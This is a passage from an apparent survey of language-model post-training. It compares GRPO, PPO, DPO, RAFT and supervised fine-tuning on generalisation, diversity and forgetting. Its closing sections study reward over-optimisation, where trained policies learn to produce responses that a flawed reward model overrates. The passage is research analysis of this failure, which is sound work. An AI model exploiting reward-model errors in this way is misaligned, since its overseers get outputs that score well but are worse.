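| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and -0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the deliberately compressed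 one contributed to the negative correlation with accuracy.

Reward variance cannot explain Swamy and colleagues' results, because online DPO used only which samples scored highest and lowest. Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores. For a policy gradient, however, the explicit models in the earlier comparison have a second advantage, which is that they separate responses more widely. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones.

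Because reward variance depends on the policy's outputs, a reward model can suit one policy better than another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy was also the least accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Training with this reward model produced the largest increase in the reward being optimized, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward.

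## Policy gradients against fine-tuning on checked successes

In most comparisons so far, a reward model scored the new samples, so a method could do better either by using the scores more effectively or by being less misled by their errors. Mathematics and programming tasks remove this ambiguity because a program can check the answers. If two methods train on the same prompts with the same exact checker, any difference must come from how they use the results.

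These checks differ from human preferences. A correct answer stays correct whatever else the model writes, but RLHF usually subtracts a batch average from the reward model's scores, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the same response can count as good in one batch and bad in another. Findings about how often to draw new samples and whether to train on bad ones should still be relevant to RLHF, since PPO and GRPO use samples in the same way with either kind of reward. Findings about skipping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong carry over less well, because a reward model rarely gives several responses the same score.

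The supervised method in this section, rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct answers, uses no preference pairs.

### How GRPO weights prompts

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a group's answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The group's average reward is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

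If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. The table compares the two methods for groups of eight answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: each right answer | GRPO: each wrong answer | GRPO: total upward weight | Fine-tuning: total upward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
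| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 8 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives the most weight to prompts the model has already mastered. GRPO ignores those and gives the most weight to prompts the model solves half the time. At a 50% success rate, a group of eight samples contains both successes and failures 99% of the time, compared with 34% at a success rate of 5% and 8% at 99%. GRPO therefore filters prompts automatically, and the prompts it favors change as the model improves.

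### The same problems and checker for both methods

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested whether this filter explains GRPO's advantage, using a counting task from *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026). In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the lower median, which is 652.

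Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, or a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. This curation applied GRPO's filter in advance.

For fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each problem from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes, choosing the learning rate and number of passes from a sweep of 27 runs. GRPO drew eight answers to each of eight problems at each of 300 steps, with a single untuned recipe. This came to 19,200 answers on each problem set. Fine-tuning drew the same number on the easy and mixed sets, but 14,016 on the curated set.

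The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, in per cent, averaged over three seeds. The starting model scored 67.3.

| Method | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| The same, in three rounds of sampling | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points. Most of its gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, the fine-tuned models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. On the 100 easiest, every method scored between 92% and 97%.

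Two controls, each run once, show that GRPO needed accurate rewards. With the mixed problems and the same seed, GRPO reached 78.7% when it rewarded correct answers, 63.7% when it rewarded any clearly stated answer, and 47.7% when it assigned rewards at random.

GRPO made the model more reliable but did not increase the number of problems it could solve. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98.0% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

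Fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated problems than on the mixed ones, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage. That difference is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Curation made little difference to GRPO, which was already filtering the problems. On the mixed set, the share of groups that gave no gradient rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

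Drawing new samples in three rounds of fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap on the curated set (3.2 of 10.9 points). The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failures, its 300 refreshes, its higher learning rate or its additional samples; the experiment did not separate these factors.

The experiment covered one artificial task and one model, and Chaudhry trained only a small set of added weights. GRPO's answers were longer and more often reached the limit of 4,352 tokens, which counted as a failure. GRPO still led by at least 6.0 points on the test set when those answers were treated in the way least favourable to it. On a set of harder problems, 20% to 55% of its answers reached the limit, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion from that set.

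The fine-tuning baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. It used every distinct correct answer, so easy problems dominated its data. Hard problems made up about a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers.

### Removing failures and fresh samples separately

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) removed the two components from GRPO one at a time. Its models judged programs instead of writing them. Each model read two to five programs and, without running them, had to pick the only one that passed every test.

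They used RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, to train without failures. Here it drew new samples after every update. They used DPO on a fixed set of right and wrong verdicts to train without fresh samples, and SFT on only the right verdicts from that set to train without either. All the methods took the same number of gradient steps. The table gives average percentage accuracy over four test sets, where guessing would score 32.1%.

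| Method | Failures | Fresh samples | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| RAFT | No | Yes | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | Yes | Partly | 39.0 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Yes | Yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

Removing failures lowered scores by 12 to 13 points at every model size. Removing fresh samples lowered them by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 7 at 14 billion. At that size, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per step as GRPO. When the wrong programs were nearly right, all three methods scored within 3 points of one another at the largest size.

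At the smallest size, the RAFT and DPO models lost much of their accuracy by failing to give a readable verdict. GRPO's model gave one 99% of the time, RAFT's 73% and DPO's 43%. Dividing accuracy by these rates gives about 45% correct among GRPO's readable verdicts, 44% among RAFT's and 49% among DPO's. RAFT's and DPO's models may have failed to finish mostly on difficult cases, which would inflate their figures. Even so, GRPO's advantage at this size seems to come largely from finishing its answers. GRPO penalised badly formatted answers, whereas RAFT discarded them. The larger DPO models rarely had this problem, so it doesn't explain why they also did worse than GRPO's.

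RAFT's results also depended on how many correct answers it kept. With the 14B model, training on all of them gave 51.2%, while keeping at most five per problem gave the 67.2% in the table. This 16-point gain is larger than the 13 points that still separated RAFT from GRPO. Chaudhry's fine-tuning did not limit the number of correct answers per problem. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different seeds.

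### Studies that found a small gap

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on successes, could nearly match GRPO. In each round, they took 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000 and sampled four answers to each from the current model. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

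| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE on mixed groups only | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds. By then its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, had fallen sharply. Raising the upper clipping limit slowed the fall in entropy and improved later results. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps by keeping the model's answers varied, which fits the endpoint probing of GRPO described earlier.

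They attribute GRPO's lead over REINFORCE mainly to its filter. Their REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of -1 and used no baseline, so it pushed down every answer to a problem the model could not solve. Dropping problems with no right answers gave the largest improvement, while dropping those with only right answers helped little. Another of their tests complicates this explanation, because subtracting each group's average reward also reduces the advantages in an all-wrong group to zero, yet it did not improve the reward on its own.

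Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is essentially supervised learning. If a checker marks each answer right or wrong and every token shares the answer's advantage, GRPO reduces to raising the probability of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning and test it with equal weights on right and wrong answers. But this method samples from the current policy and has a negative gradient, so it is closer to a policy gradient than to SFT as defined here. *NFT* (2025) starts from supervised learning and uses a loss that also includes wrong answers. Its gradient equals GRPO's when every sample comes from the current policy.

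Samineni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |
| Successes and failures, equal weights | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
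| Successes only | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Failures only | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On GSM8K, every method finished within about 4 points of GRPO. Part of each method's gain may have come from the model learning the answer format, because DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already trained for mathematics, scored only 0.07% before training and more than 80% afterwards. On Countdown, training only on successes beat GRPO with the smaller model but scored 18 points below it with the larger one.

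### Training only on failures

The Countdown models learned nothing from training on failures alone, but this approach worked well for Zhu and colleagues. They sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of 7,500 problems in the MATH dataset, then trained the model on either only the right answers or only the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. The AIME 2025 competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

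| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on failures came within a point of GRPO on both tests when the model had one attempt, and did better than GRPO when it had 256. With 256 attempts, training only on successes made the model worse on both tests than it was before training.

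Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same arithmetic as the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from a wrong answer goes mostly to the model's other likely choices. This helps if those choices are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems, so its other likely choices often included a right answer. The Countdown models solved fewer than one problem in a thousand, so the probability taken from one wrong answer mostly went to other wrong answers.

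Training on right answers and training on wrong answers should move the policy in the same average direction when the samples are fresh, by the identity derived earlier for winners and losers. Random variation in sampling may explain why the two affected variety so differently. Once the model always solves a problem, training on successes should have no average effect, but each batch still raises the probability of the answers that happened to appear in it. Those answers then appear more often in later batches, until a few dominate. Training on failures makes no updates on that problem because there are no failures left to sample.

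Training on failures alone lowered performance after hundreds of steps, but including successes at one-tenth weight prevented this. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. The kind of failure may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, for use as negative examples.

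### Why the size of the gap varies

The table shows how far GRPO finished ahead of training only on successes. A negative number means that GRPO did worse.

| Study and task | Training problems | New samples for the successes-only method | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, counting | 73 to 100 | Drawn once | 8.4 to 10.9 |
| Chaudhry, counting | 73 | Three rounds | 7.7 |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | 860,000 | Every batch | 2.5 to 4.0 |
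| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | 860,000 | Every batch | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, MATH | 7,500 | Every batch | 2.2 |
| Samineni and colleagues, GSM8K | 7,500 | From the current model | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Samineni and colleagues, Countdown | 8,000 | From the current model | -6.3 to 17.9 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, judging programs | 50,000 | Every update | 12.1 to 13.3 |

Fresh samples explain part of the variation. *DeepSeekMath* reported the same pattern in 2024. Fine-tuning on repeatedly refreshed successes beat fine-tuning on successes drawn once, and GRPO beat both. But Venkatkrishna and colleagues refreshed RAFT's samples after every update and still found a large gap.

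The balance between easy and hard problems may explain more of it. Xiong and colleagues drew only four answers per problem at a time, so an easy problem could supply at most four times as many successes as a hard one that the model solved once. In Chaudhry's experiment, an easy problem could supply up to 192 successes, and the model trained on them repeatedly.

This also helps explain why filtering improved REINFORCE but not fine-tuning. A problem with no correct answers cannot harm fine-tuning, because it gives the model nothing to imitate. Chaudhry's curation removed 20 of the 34 hard problems in the mixed set, at least 15 of which had a correct answer among their 192 samples, so the filter removed some of the rare correct answers that fine-tuning most needed.

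Failures seem most useful when the model already succeeds fairly often, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but none of these studies fully separates the effect of using failures from the effect of how much each problem contributes to training. A more direct test would rerun Chaudhry's comparison, but with the fine-tuned model drawing new samples at every step and training on the same number of successes from each problem. If GRPO still did better, its lead would be easier to attribute to its use of failures.

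## Generalisation, diversity, forgetting and reward exploitation

Most of the comparisons so far measured how good the models' answers were on prompts like those in training. Adding a policy-gradient stage also affects how well a model handles unfamiliar prompts, how varied its answers are, how much it forgets, and how far it exploits mistakes in its reward model. Most studies of these effects compare it with SFT on demonstrations rather than winner-only fine-tuning.

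### Unfamiliar prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO using LLaMA 7B, a weak model by current standards. For summarization, they trained the SFT and reward models on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data. They tested the resulting summarizers on new Reddit posts and on news articles, using GPT-4 to compare each summary to a reference. For general instructions, they tested AlpacaFarm's models on familiar kinds of prompt, on AlpacaEval's more varied prompts, and on instructions with several connected steps.

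Best-of-16 and PPO both beat SFT on every test set. Best-of-16 was better for summaries and PPO for instructions. But all three methods lost about the same amount of quality when they moved from Reddit to news, and again on AlpacaEval. PPO lost much less than SFT only on the instructions with several steps.

GPT-4's judgments may also have exaggerated PPO's lead on news. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summary to the reference 24% of the time and SFT's 8% of the time. Two people judging the same summaries preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, though such a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

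### Less varied answers

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, compared the summaries' meanings with an embedding model, and checked how often sentences contradicted each other instead of agreeing. With LLaMA, PPO greatly reduced the first two measures but left the third about the same. The table gives their scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an older model family from Meta. Higher scores mean more variety.

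| Measure | SFT, same post | PPO, same post | SFT, different posts | PPO, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | -1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The PPO model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. With LLaMA and the smaller OPT models, PPO also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. Early tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the diversity measures used suit short texts.

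Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 lowered both the win rate and the variety of summaries for each post. In theory, the best policy approaches the SFT model as $\beta$ grows, so PPO was probably far from the optimum in those runs.

GX-Chen and colleagues pointed out that the RLHF objective can itself favour a narrow range of answers. In the four-response example, two samples from the starting policy are the same response 36.5% of the time. The figure is 29.5% for a policy that perfectly imitates the winning responses. At the RLHF optimum, it is 26.8% with $\beta = 1$ but almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$.

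More recent models lose variety at other stages too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two models, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, and Instruct lost most of its variety during DPO. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Think had only 36% of the base model's variety after SFT, and reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct. Some of this loss is harmless, because a model that usually solves a problem has fewer wrong answers to vary. After SFT, Think was right 92% of the time on GSM8K but only 50% of the time on geometry, where it kept 54% of the variety.

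### Forgetting at equal performance

Training on a new task can erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six older benchmarks. Models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the older benchmarks, while those trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by forgetting more, especially in mathematics.

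The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small image classifier that had already learned to recognise clothes and digits, which they trained further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many policies were perfect. SFT taught one arbitrary choice of labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothes, whereas measures of how far its weights moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

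SFT on the fully correct labelling closest to the base classifier led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a classifier trained by reinforcement learning also matched that classifier's trade-off. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from which answers the model learned.

Negative gradients did not explain the difference. On the chemistry task, a version of REINFORCE trained only on fresh correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, did train on wrong answers but forgot roughly as much as SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that REINFORCE could retain old skills as well as GRPO, and likewise attributed the protection to fresh samples.

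### Why fresh samples favour nearby solutions

Suppose a model starts with policy $p$ and a set $S$ of its possible answers is right. Keeping only the right answers among its samples gives the distribution $q_S(y) = p(y)/p(S)$. For any policy $q$ that is always right,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_S) + \log \frac{1}{p(S)}$$

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $q_S$. Filtering the model's own samples therefore gives the perfect policy closest to the original model.

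In the four-response example, suppose C and D are both right. The policy initially writes C 15% of the time and D 5%, so its filtered samples are 75% C and 25% D, and their KL divergence from the initial policy is 1.61. Training on a teacher who always demonstrates D also leads to perfect accuracy, but the divergence is 3.00.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients find the closest perfect policy under certain conditions. Exact gradient steps on four free logits get close to that policy but don't reach it. C's logit initially rises three times as fast as D's because C is three times as common. With small steps, by the time the policy reaches 99% accuracy, it outputs C 98% of the time and D less than 1%. The divergence is then 1.79, still well below 3.00, but the policy has almost stopped producing D, which is as good an answer as C.

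### Replies from 2026

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from its training settings. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points on older skills. They also revisited a case from *Retaining by Doing* in which SFT had made Llama-3.1-8B forget badly. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

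They then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself that can see the demonstration. They chose settings for both methods based on the sum of the new-task score and the average score on older tasks. The table gives the changes in percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on older skills | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss on older skills |
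|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Fresh samples made a clear difference only on the bar exam, though SDFT also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the experiments in *RL's Razor*, which had also tried many settings, so poor tuning explains those results only if the gentlest settings were left out.

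*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about distilling a teacher's token probabilities into a student model. At the same learning rate, students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison when they did not train on their own samples. The learning rate had a larger effect than the source of the samples.

The KL rule has had mixed results in later tests. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Larger divergences went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting of how to follow instructions on another, although each correlation came from only six runs. A result in *Retaining by Doing* is also puzzling. SFT on answers from the starting policy caused severe forgetting, while refreshing the answers at the start of each pass reduced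 it. If the researchers kept only correct answers, their training data followed the perfect policy closest to the starting one, so the distance to the target cannot explain the forgetting.

The match between teacher and student still seems to matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much more forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is from the teacher's family. The Qwen3 student even scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

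Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose skills. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual test problems during GRPO and found that models lost some of the ability they had gained or started with. Mixing earlier successful answers back into training helped preserve the share of problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts. A KL penalty may not prevent forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO measures the penalty only on the current task's prompts, so the penalty protects an earlier task only if its prompts are similar.

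### Over-optimising a reward model

Any reward model scores some bad responses too highly. If training keeps raising the policy's score, the policy can eventually learn to produce these responses and get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

Suppose the policy in the four-response example also writes a fifth response, E, 0.1% of the time. E has a true reward of 0, the same as A, but the reward model scores it 5. The table shows the RLHF optimum as the KL penalty weakens.

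| $\beta$ | Probability of E | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.56 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.96 | 0.05 |

As a policy is optimised against a reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern in GPT-3 models. Because human labels would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs instead. The researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

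If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so with invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak would come at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its formula fails near the starting policy, where the slope becomes infinite.

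PPO moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward. KL divergence therefore cannot show which of two methods has over-optimised more.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models learned almost nothing. Four passes over the same data did no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, since it didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on PPO's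 settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the measurement with a larger gold reward model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. Their formula also includes the number of comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n and direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities rather than PPO, so their results don't update the curve for PPO.

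Better reward models have not eliminated over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before judging are more accurate on validation tests than models that give only a verdict, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a policy against them.

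### DPO over-optimises too

DPO follows a similar curve, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a different loss) at seven values of $\beta$. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. Larger models degraded less, as did models trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

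The cause differs from that in PPO, which keeps sending new responses to the reward model, including ones the model scores inaccurately. DPO never scores new responses, and its loss can stay low while probability moves to responses outside the preference pairs, as the earlier three-response examples showed.

### Why imitating winners is less exposed

Winner-only fine-tuning does not maximise the score, and it can raise a response's probability only by a limited factor. When both responses in a pair come from the policy, the earlier formula for a response's share of the winners implies that perfect imitation can at most double its probability. In the example, E could rise from 0.1% to no more than 0.2%, even if annotators always chose it. Imitating the response that the reward model scores highest among $n$ samples can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, whereas the RLHF optimum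 with $\beta = 0.25$ makes E nearly a thousand times as likely.

The same limit applies to good responses. A response as rare as D, at 5%, could reach only 10% in one round, however strongly people preferred it. Each new round of sampling and imitation can double the probability again, so the possible gain and the exposure both grow with the number of rounds.

Winner-only fine-tuning also copies annotators' mistaken preferences. In AlpacaFarm, where crowdworkers favoured longer answers, this fine-tuning lengthened the model's answers, but PPO lengthened them far more. Although some of that extra length may have been useful detail, the comparison fits the idea that imitation passes on a bias in the labels and optimisation amplifies it.
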